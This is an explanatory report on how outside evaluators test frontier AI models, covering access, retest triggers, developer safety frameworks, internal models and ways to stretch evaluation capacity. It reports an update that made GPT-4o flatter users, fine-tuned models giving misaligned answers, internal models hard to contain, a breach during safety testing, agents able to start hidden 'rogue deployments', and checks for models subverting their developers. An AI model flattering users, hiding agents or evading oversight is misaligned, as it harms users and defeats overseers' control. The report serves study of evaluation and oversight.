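Evaluators outside a few rich countries have less choice, even when they take part in official tests. To study this, Adan and colleagues separate *design authority*, which includes choosing what to test and how to score it, from *infrastructure authority*, which is control over the computing, data, funding and model access an evaluation needs.

The researchers searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also coded the roles that the ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes played in the network's three published joint exercises. The United States missed one exercise, which left 29 records.

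In four of the 12 projects, outside institutions controlled the infrastructure and all or part of the design, while Africans contributed data, annotation or some of the tasks. In five, Africans led the design but controlled none of the infrastructure needed to run tests. In the other three, they led the design and had at least partial control of the infrastructure. Only two projects, Sunbird AI's work on speech recognition and the SAfriSenti study of sentiment analysis, had full control of both design and infrastructure and what the researchers considered high independence.

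Money was not always the obstacle. Sunbird's study of how much speech data a model needs used only about 20 hours of GPU time. A Barcelona-led study of fetal ultrasound ran on one consumer graphics card, but the African hospitals that supplied the scans did not design the study or analyse the data.

Dependence on outside resources can narrow the choice of models. The Uhura benchmark, designed by the African research community Masakhane, tested OpenAI and Anthropic models through their commercial interfaces, using free credits from OpenAI. Free credits make a company's models cheaper to test than its competitors', though Adan and colleagues don't show that the credits determined which models were tested. None of the five projects on capability benchmarks had secured computing resources beyond those for its current work, so none could count on testing the next year's models. No project documented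 access to a model before release.

The institutes that led the international exercises also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, first annotated answers in Kiswahili and later designed tasks about fraud and phishing. The published reports don't record Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Since Canada is wealthy, national income can't be the whole explanation. In the exercise on AI agents, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan experts could have spotted errors in Kiswahili, but the scoring tools belonged to the lead institutes.

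The study relies on public documents, which may omit some of what participants did and can't show whether Kenya or Canada chose a smaller role. Its 12 projects aren't a representative sample. The researchers found that independence follows control of infrastructure, but they acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The more informative result is that leading the design never produced more than partial independence without full control of the infrastructure.

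The study shows that joining an evaluation is different from deciding what it covers, which matters when a government cites international testing as evidence of wide scrutiny. It doesn't measure whether dependent evaluators choose different models from independent ones.

### Does voluntary access bias the choice of models?

Critics of the voluntary system argue that companies end up choosing which models outsiders test. A company that expects an embarrassing result can withhold the model. An evaluator that depends on being invited back also has a reason to avoid tests the company dislikes. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side".

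METR's record seems to fit this argument, since all its reports written in partnership with a developer are about models from OpenAI or Anthropic. But those companies also make many of the strongest models, so METR might have chosen much the same ones even if it could have tested any model. Mythos 5.1, the clearest case of a model withheld from a tester, was withheld after a request from the US government. Nobody has shown that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, though a company that withheld a model for that reason would be unlikely to announce it.

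Supporters of voluntary access say it gives evaluators things they could not get from companies' public products, such as copies of models without safeguards and the raw chains of thought of unreleased models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, favours having developers share models with materially new abilities a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. It warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whoever holds power next.

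A July article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argued instead that the Fable 5 shutdown showed the voluntary approach failing, and that the country needs the kind of licensing body the order was written to avoid. It added that unpredictable pauses push customers towards Chinese models.

Voluntary cooperation gives evaluators deeper access to the models they receive, but no say over the models they don't receive. A regulator can compel a company to hand over a model, but it would struggle to compel the informal help that makes a test go well, such as an engineer explaining why the software keeps crashing. It is unclear whether companies would still give this help if evaluators had a legal right to demand models.

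In the EU, the Commission can demand access to a particular model, and companies that signed the EU's code of practice also invite outside evaluators themselves. If signatories still share as much with outside evaluators after the Commission first uses its power, the case for letting developers choose which models are tested will be much weaker.

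## When updates, variants and internal models are tested

After testing a model, evaluators must decide how long the result remains valid. Developers keep changing models after release, other people modify copies, and companies use some versions that the public never sees. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

Retesting after every change would use up most of an evaluator's capacity. If each model needed an initial test and a retest after each of four significant updates a year, a team that could complete 26 evaluations a year would keep up with only five models. Evaluators therefore need a way to tell which changes warrant a retest.

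### Three triggers for a new test

The AI Security Institute has proposed three kinds of event that should prompt a retest:

- The model beats the previous state of the art on general benchmarks, either during training or after release.
- The developer significantly changes the system, for example by connecting it to web search or other software, letting it handle longer texts, fine-tuning it for a particular field or allowing customers to fine-tune it.
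- Someone outside the company finds a way to get more out of the model, such as better agent software or a new method of getting past its safeguards.

The third kind is the easiest to miss because the model hasn't changed and has no new version number. It can matter a lot, as AISI found when the same models did far better on its hacking tests with a higher token limit.

The first trigger catches only gains in ability. An update can also make a model more deceptive, or easier to talk into helping with a crime, without improving its benchmark scores. The second trigger would catch this only if somebody judged the update significant.

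Brundage and colleagues suggest giving results an expiry condition instead. Each finding would come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and would lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. Auditors would combine occasional deep assessments with reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and software would monitor the live service for changes. This is safer than relying on triggers, because somebody has to show that an old result still holds, rather than letting it stand until somebody finds a reason to doubt it. However, many results would probably lapse before anyone had time to replace them.

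A quick automated test could show whether an update needs a closer look, provided the test is still hard enough to detect a change. OpenAI reported in its system card for *ChatGPT agent*, a 2025 product, that recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard set of prohibited requests, so the set was no longer useful for detecting incremental changes.

### What the developers' own rules require

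Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a safety framework with rules about which new versions need a full assessment. All three frameworks' rules depend mainly on whether the model has become more capable, and each company judges this for its own models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer ties its main risk assessment to each release. Under the version in force since July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed. Anthropic can leave smaller updates to the next report, though it also issues system cards with its releases. A report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date might not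 appear in one for about seven months.

Until February 2026, Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment of any model that showed a fourfold gain in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It also required one after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation. These thresholds were crude, but they left less room for interpretation than "significantly more capable" does.

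OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not addressed by existing safeguards. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights. It also includes incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) if they show "unexpectedly significant" gains. An internal Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases.

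But OpenAI has to test an update to discover an unexpected gain. In a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says only that it "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. The main framework could also change soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way after OpenAI's Astra model came close to the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking.

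Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the clearest sequence of steps. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. Later versions first get a smaller check that considers their origin, size and benchmark scores, usually after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Google repeats the full assessment only if the model has materially improved and Google believes the improvement could undermine its earlier case that the risks were acceptable.

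The previous version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, had only the first of these two conditions. The second is reasonable because a model that has become much better at translation may be no more useful to a terrorist. But the second condition also lets Google skip a full assessment of a much more capable model if Google thinks its old argument still works.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google (April 2026) |
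|---|---|---|---|
| When a later version needs a new assessment | It is significantly more capable than any model already analysed | It could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address | It has materially improved, and this could undermine the earlier safety case |
| Smaller updates | Wait for the next Risk Report | Usually outside the framework | Get a lighter check |
| Models used only inside the company | Analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | Covered if they are agents that substantially extend the frontier | Checks "as appropriate"; full assessment tied to external release |

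*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. The paper found that vague wording made it hard to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its commitments. It assessed earlier versions of the Anthropic and Google frameworks, but words such as "significantly" and "material" in the current versions cause the same problem. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and vague wording makes a violation harder to prove.

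### Two OpenAI releases in April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to programmers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and would not get a separate system card. GPT-4.1 was better at programming than the older GPT-4o, but OpenAI already had more capable reasoning models.

This was a reasonable argument about dangerous abilities, because a weaker model is unlikely to cross a threshold that a stronger one has stayed below. But a system card also covers how often a model refuses harmful requests and how it behaves under pressure, and a model's capability rank is a poor predictor of either. Within ten days, for example, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o fine-tuned the same way.

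In May 2025, OpenAI launched a public web page of safety test results, including results for GPT-4.1. California's SB 53 has since made it harder for developers to skip a report by calling a model non-frontier, because the law defines frontier models by training compute, regardless of how they rank against the developer's other products. It also requires reports for substantially modified frontier models. It's unclear whether GPT-4.1 would have qualified, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train the model.

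The other case was an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI released it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. One change had been to reward the model using ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that this had weakened another part of the training that had limited flattery.

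The update had passed OpenAI's checks. It did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and trusted the favourable numbers. OpenAI had also expected the change to be subtle and hadn't planned to announce it.

A rule based on dangerous abilities would not have caught this problem, since the update made the model no better at hacking or biology. OpenAI afterwards promised to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch even when test scores were good. It also planned to test for flattery, give more weight to testers' impressions and add an optional trial phase for some updates. The system card for GPT-5, released that August, included results on flattery. Such tests help with flattery, but OpenAI will still depend on its testers' judgement to notice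 problems it hasn't thought to measure.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" provision

Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), companies must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the EU market, but they needn't repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. They also run lighter tests at points they choose, such as a stage of training or a change in who can use the model.

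An appendix goes further for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, known as the reference model. Its developer doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators. It may also be able to skip publishing a summary of its risk report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The reference has to be a model already shown to comply with the code, and the new model must meet three conditions:

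- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause serious harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The company knows of no difference in the model's design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

The provision makes sense for a small, cheap version of a model that outsiders have already examined, because it frees the evaluators to test something new. Its main weakness is that it relies on lightweight benchmarks, which AISI warns can't support strong conclusions on their own. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users shows that a model can do well on the available tests and still behave worse than its predecessor. The company also chooses the benchmarks and makes the comparison itself.

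Small differences could also add up. Suppose a company treats a one-point difference on a benchmark as negligible and compares each new model only with the one before it. After ten releases, the latest model could score ten points higher than the last one outsiders tested. The company could catch this by comparing each new model with that earlier model instead.

The provision also favours established developers. A company rarely knows enough about a competitor's model to use it as a reference, so a new company has nothing to compare its first model with.

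OpenAI also applies the provision to updates of existing reports. Every six months, it decides whether to update the risk reports for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the existing model counts as similarly safe or safer. The exception for upcoming releases could apply often because large developers release models frequently, and people may keep using the older model long after its replacement arrives. A serious incident or a material change in the model's abilities can still require an update at any time.

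The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that the code also lets a company do without outside evaluators if it can't find any after "reasonable efforts". Few organisations can do this work, so the shortage of evaluators could become a valid reason for releasing a model without an outside test.

### The version tested and the version released

Even when evaluators test a model thoroughly before release, people may end up using a slightly different version. According to OpenAI's system card for o1, its first full reasoning model, outside red-teamers and OpenAI's own dangerous-capability testers used a "near-final checkpoint", a copy saved shortly before training finished. OpenAI then trained the model further to follow instructions and format its answers better, and released it on 5 December 2024. It judged that the earlier results still applied.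 On 17 December it launched another improved version, which the card did not cover.

OpenAI may have been right that the differences were small. But agents often fail dangerous-capability tests because of simple mistakes, such as putting a command in the wrong format, so an update that improves formatting could raise a model's score on long tasks even if the model has learned nothing new about hacking. OpenAI could have found out by rerunning a few of the most sensitive tests on the released version.

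Some mismatch between the tested model and the released one is hard to avoid. If outside evaluators need two weeks for a test and the developer keeps training until a few days before launch, the evaluators have to start with an unfinished model. The earlier they start, the more likely the model is to change afterwards.

Evaluators sometimes deliberately test a version other than the released one. OpenAI's framework calls for testing dangerous capabilities on a copy that almost never refuses. That copy is right for measuring ability, but evaluators have to test the product's safeguards on the released version, with the same filters and settings that customers get.

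### Copies that other people have changed

People may be using a version of an open-weight model that its developer has never seen. Evaluators can't test every version, so they need to know when a test of the original is still informative.

| Change to the copy | Earlier results on dangerous abilities | Earlier results on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Compression for cheaper hardware | Usually still useful as an upper limit | Need checking |
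| Removal of refusals | Still useful if evaluators got past the refusals in the original | No longer valid |
| Training for a special field | Unreliable in that field | Need checking |
| New tools or agent software | May be too low | Need checking |

A finding that a model is dangerous is more likely to hold for its copies than a finding that it is safe. If the original can help someone build a weapon, most copies probably can too, and evaluators can issue a warning about all of them. Even if the original can't, somebody may be able to train a copy that can.

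OpenAI's framework recommends that testers fine-tune a model themselves if its weights are going to be published. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, training the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger level. A test like this gives some information about thousands of future copies at once, but other people may later make more capable copies with better training methods or data.

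OpenAI also has a rule for versions it makes by distilling, fine-tuning or compressing its own models. If the original stayed below the "High" level, the new version ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in ability. This rule works better for a company that knows exactly what it changed than for an outsider looking at an unfamiliar copy on Hugging Face.

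The people who make the most worrying copies of a model, those that no longer refuse harmful requests, usually have no legal duty to test them. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally acquires a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

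### Models that never reach the public

Evaluators who choose from lists of public releases will miss models that companies keep for their own use. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Axios also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

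If companies did stop releasing their strongest models, counts of launches would no longer include those models. The share of released models that evaluators had tested might rise while the most capable models went untested.

How much testing internal models matters depends on the risk. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon is much less dangerous while only the developer's employees can use it, so release is the most important time to test for that kind of misuse. But a model that acts against its developer's wishes can cause harm as soon as the developer starts running it, and a model that speeds up AI research may have its largest effect inside the company.

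In July 2026 Axios reported that some evaluators wanted third-party testing during training instead of just before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that external release was no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face breach supports his argument, since it happened during safety testing and delaying the release would not have prevented it. California later sued OpenAI, alleging that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

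Testing during training has drawbacks. A training run can produce many checkpoints, and a result for one may not hold for the next. Outsiders would also need much deeper access than they need to test a finished product. Testing a dangerous model can also be risky, as the breach showed. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier tests and tighter containment would help but would not solve the underlying problem of containing something much smarter than its makers.

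OpenAI has accepted part of the argument. In September 2026, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases (complete, evidence-based arguments about the risks). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate precautions for research, internal use and release, including alignment tests for models used internally.

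Outsiders still depend on companies to tell them what these internal checks find. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that tests of Astra, then unreleased, could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of models at that level, whether or not the company plans to release them. Anthropic's policy gives it 30 days to analyse an internal model that poses significantly greater risks, but the 30 days begin only when Anthropic decides it has such a model. SB 53 requires large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks, but not to let outsiders test the models.

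On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments cover models during training and internal use. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the internals of models as they train. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

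For Apollo's part, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post by thezvi that quotes the terms. They will check whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, and whether models have attempted it during internal use. They will also check whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. A test of the finished product could answer only some of these questions, because the evidence for the others is in training data and internal records.

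The access is still narrower than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that this kind of work had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

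Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. These terms should make it hard for OpenAI to hide a bad result without readers noticing. They give Apollo less control over which models it examines, because OpenAI has agreed to share only "selected" public and unreleased models.

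## Ways to cover more models with limited capacity

Agreements like OpenAI's give evaluators more to examine but no additional staff. To cover more models with the staff they have, evaluators can test most models lightly and only a few deeply, predict results from quicker tests, share tools and findings, or assess a whole company at once. All of these methods save time by giving up some information about individual models.

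### Light tests for most models, deep tests for a few

In October 2024 the AI Security Institute described a pilot system with three tiers of testing. Worrying or surprising results at one tier lead to more intensive tests at the next.

| Tier | What evaluators do | How long it takes | When they use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting | To find possible concerns quickly |
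| Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attack strategies and some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks | When light tests suggest a worrying gain in ability over the previous best models |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with a human uplift study | Several weeks | After a large jump in ability, or worrying results at the standard tier |

AISI called the tiers a work in progress and an ideal to aim for, so its actual tests may not have followed them closely.

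An example shows how much time such a system could save. Suppose there are 95 models to test, as many as Stanford HAI counted for 2025. The other numbers are invented. Ten of the models are dangerous, and a one-week screen catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 8 dangerous models and, on average, 8.5 harmless ones. Each flagged model gets a four-week deep test, which the example assumes is always right. The total is:

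95 × 1 + (8 + 8.5) × 4 = 161 team-weeks

Deep tests of all 95 models would take 380 team-weeks. With the screen, evaluators need four full-time teams instead of eight, but they miss two dangerous models. Other assumptions give different results:

| Approach | Models given a deep test | Team-weeks | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-test everything | 95 | 380 | 0 |
| Screen as described | 16.5 | 161 | 2 |
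| Same screen, but it takes two weeks | 16.5 | 256 | 2 |
| Screen that catches 95% but wrongly flags 30% | 35 | 235 | 0.5 |
| Screen that catches only 50% | 13.5 | 149 | 5 |
| No screen; deep-test 40 models chosen at random | 40 | 160 | 5.8 |

Screening finds eight of the ten dangerous models in about 160 team-weeks, while random selection finds about four in the same time. The screen that catches only half of the dangerous models takes the least time of any option in the table, because it sends fewer models on for deep tests. Evaluators therefore can't judge a screen by how much time it saves.

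Evaluators also need to know how many dangerous models the screen misses, which is hard to measure. If the screen wrongly flags a harmless model, the four-week deep test corrects the mistake, but nobody checks the models it clears. Evaluators could deep-test a random sample of the cleared models, but few of those are dangerous. In the example, two of about 78 cleared models are dangerous, so a sample of ten would have only a 24% chance of including at least one of them. If all ten were harmless, evaluators could be confident only that fewer than about a quarter of the cleared models were dangerous, and the tests would have taken 40 team-weeks.

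The models that a quick screen misses are also unlikely to be a random selection. AISI warns that light tests give evaluators little confidence that they have seen the most a model can do. The newest models gain the most from extra computing power and careful elicitation, so a quick screen will probably underestimate them more than older ones.

Another weakness of AISI's trigger for the standard tier is that it compares a model with the previous best. An open-weight model that catches up with a closed one hasn't exceeded the state of the art, yet it may give many more people access to a dangerous ability. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a strict reading of the trigger, that result would not have led to further tests. A fixed ability threshold, or a lower threshold for open-weight models, would avoid this problem.

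### Predicting an expensive score from cheap ones

METR takes at least a week or two to measure a model's time horizon, while developers often publish scores on benchmarks that are easier to run when they release a model. If those scores and the time horizon mostly reflect the same underlying ability, anyone can use the scores to estimate the time horizon.

One way to do this starts with item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, *b*. The chance that a model solves a task is:

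P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here *a* describes how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and a model one point stronger has a 73% chance. The next step is to plot the logarithm of time horizon against ability for the models METR has already measured, and fit a line. That line then gives a predicted time horizon for a new model based on its ability.

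In February 2026 an independent forecaster used this method to estimate the time horizons of GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 before METR had published them. The forecaster used ten benchmarks of agent tasks and difficult reasoning, and fitted the line to eight models from 2025. The line matched METR's figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 very well, but this is weak evidence that the method works, because both models seem to have been among the eight used to fit it.

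The forecast put Opus 4.6 well ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex. Only one of the ten benchmarks had scores for both models, and GPT-5.3-Codex led on that one by 65% to 63%. Opus 4.6's forecast lead came mainly from its very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test that the method rated the hardest of the ten.

Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, and the forecaster added it to the data. Its ARC-AGI-2 score was so high that the method rated that test as easier than before, and it rated SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, as harder. GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither model had changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took first place with a predicted time horizon of 11 hours.

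The forecaster didn't trust the new figures much either. Developers tend to publish scores that make their models look good, which pushes predictions up. The previous Gemini model's measured time horizon was 18.5% below its fitted value, and a similar shortfall would reduce the predicted 11 hours to about nine.

Because the line is fitted to only eight models and each new model has only a few scores, a single result can change the ranking. More scores from independent testers would help, but the method would still rely on new models having the same pattern of strengths as earlier ones, and safety evaluators most want to find the model that breaks the pattern. Predicted scores are therefore more useful for deciding which model to test next than for replacing the test.

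### Stopping a test early

Evaluators can also shorten expensive tests. Most evaluations run every task the same number of times, even after the result has become clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduced optstop, a free software package that ends testing when more runs would add little. It tracks the range in which a model's true score probably lies, for each task and for groups of tasks, and ends that part of the evaluation once the range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Otherwise, the evaluation runs to its planned length.

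Pilditch, in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested the package in nine settings, which combined three kinds of scoring with three levels of model performance. In a typical evaluation of 200 tasks with ten attempts at each (2,000 runs), the package removed 57% to 97% of the runs, leaving 60 to 860. The overall conclusions were equivalent to those of the full evaluation.

Early stopping is riskiest when a model rarely succeeds. If a model carries out an attack successfully once in 200 attempts on average, there is a 78% chance that the first 50 attempts all fail, and an evaluator who stopped there might conclude that the model can't do it. Optstop therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. Cautious evaluators can first run it in "shadow mode", which completes the full evaluation and reports what Optstop would have saved.

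Optstop will probably save less on the most expensive tests. AISI tried it on public benchmarks of mathematics, science questions and writing, not on long agent tasks. METR makes six attempts at each task instead of ten, so it has fewer repeats to cut. METR is also limited more by staff time than by computing, and optstop doesn't reduce the work of investigating cheating or repairing broken tasks. Optstop should help more with tests like AISI's simulated network attacks, where a single attempt can use 100 million tokens.

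How early an evaluator can stop also depends on the purpose of the test. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, by Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, points out that ranking models, choosing one and checking progress during development need different amounts of data, and proposes stopping rules suited to common purposes. An evaluator who needs to know only whether a model is above a danger threshold can stop quickly if the model is far from it. Models close to the threshold need the most runs, and they are often the ones evaluators most need to judge correctly.

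### Sharing tools and tests

The same specialists build and run tests, so evaluators save time when they can use each other's work. AISI released its evaluation software, Inspect, to the public in April 2024. That November it added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests, and it has since released tools for isolating agents and reading records of what they did. Evaluators can also have Inspect skip further attempts at a task that a model keeps getting right or wrong, according to AISI's *Early Stopping*. METR has also released its evaluation software, Hawk, for others to use, including at least one government unit.

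Common software makes results easier to compare, but two evaluators who both use Inspect can still get different scores if they set different token limits. A fault in common software can also affect every evaluator that uses it. If each evaluator writes its own, a disagreement between their results may reveal an error, just as METR's two different results for o3 revealed how much the software mattered.

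The tests themselves are harder to share, because developers may train on tasks that become public. Evaluators can exchange tasks privately, but each additional organisation with a copy could leak them. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and that, in a later incident, attackers had probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believed that they had not reached sensitive information.

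### Testing a model together

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly. By the end of that year, their institutes had published results for two models they had tested together before release, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Joint tests don't necessarily increase the number of models tested, because two institutes may each assign a team to the same model. A joint test saves time only if both institutes would otherwise have tested the model separately, or if one has access or skills that the other lacks.

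UK AISI and CAISI published their joint July 2026 assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 a week after the model's release, but they ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. One was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage it completes, from triggering a crash to taking control of the program.

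Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model for hacking. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code they like. The strongest American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

This was enough to establish roughly where Kimi K3 stood. The estimate of its overall hacking ability had a wider margin of error than those for the other models, because the institutes based it on ExploitBench alone and had tested the others on more tasks in more areas of hacking. The assessment covered only hacking. UK AISI still planned to run its usual hacking tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public, so the joint assessment gave an early warning but did not replace the longer test.

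Evaluators would save more work by dividing the models between them and relying on each other's results. They would need similar access, similar standards and permission to share sensitive findings. The White House has asked companies to hold back new models from AISI until American officials have tested them, which makes such a division harder.

### Assessing a company instead of each model

The ten developers on the tracker launched 84 models in 2025, so an evaluator that assesses companies instead of individual models has far fewer subjects to examine.

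METR adopted this approach late in 2025. In its progress report for September to November, METR said it would periodically assess the risk of each company losing control of its AI systems, and combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry. It planned to test the most advanced models and to use evidence from real incidents, trends in ability and information requested from the companies.

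The first result was the *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, on METR's pilot with four AI companies. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR said it could state this limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

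A conclusion like this also covers models METR didn't test. If a company's most capable agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from its investigators, its weaker agents probably couldn't either, so METR has less need to test each of them for this risk. But the conclusion will not last long, because METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. It carried out a second exercise between August and October.

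METR also reviews companies' own risk assessments, which takes less work than assessing the risks from scratch. By November 2026 it had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or sections of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic argued that this conclusion also applied to future models within a stated scope. If a reviewer accepts such an argument, one review can cover models that don't exist yet, as long as someone checks that each new model is within the scope.

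Reviewers can also reject a company's argument because of weaknesses that testing the model alone would not reveal. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks from automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys.

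The main drawback is that outsiders often can't check the evidence. After 11 weeks of work at Anthropic, METR reported in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, saying the data could help competitors. METR's team disagreed about some of the estimates. Outsiders can repeat tests of a public model, but they have to trust METR, Anthropic or both for these findings.

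Companies also still decide how much evaluators can examine. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed an accord at the White House committing them to independent auditors, but it remains voluntary, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Company assessments also don't cover the thousands of modified copies of open-weight models made by other people, since no company is responsible for them all.

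### Four levels of audit

In their January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues give a further reason to assess companies. An evaluator can be right about one model and still mislead people about its developer. One version of this mistake, which they call "portfolio blindness", is examining the best-known or best-behaved product while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company. The riskier product could be a preview for business partners, a copy customised for one client or an internal tool with wider permissions. Another version is assuming that a system is safe because each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when software gives it tools and lets it work for hours.

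They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | Length | Typical access | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, and some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that are hard to elicit, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
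| AAL-2 | Months | Partial view of model internals, safety documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in systems they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All internals, and authority to examine anything in the company | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
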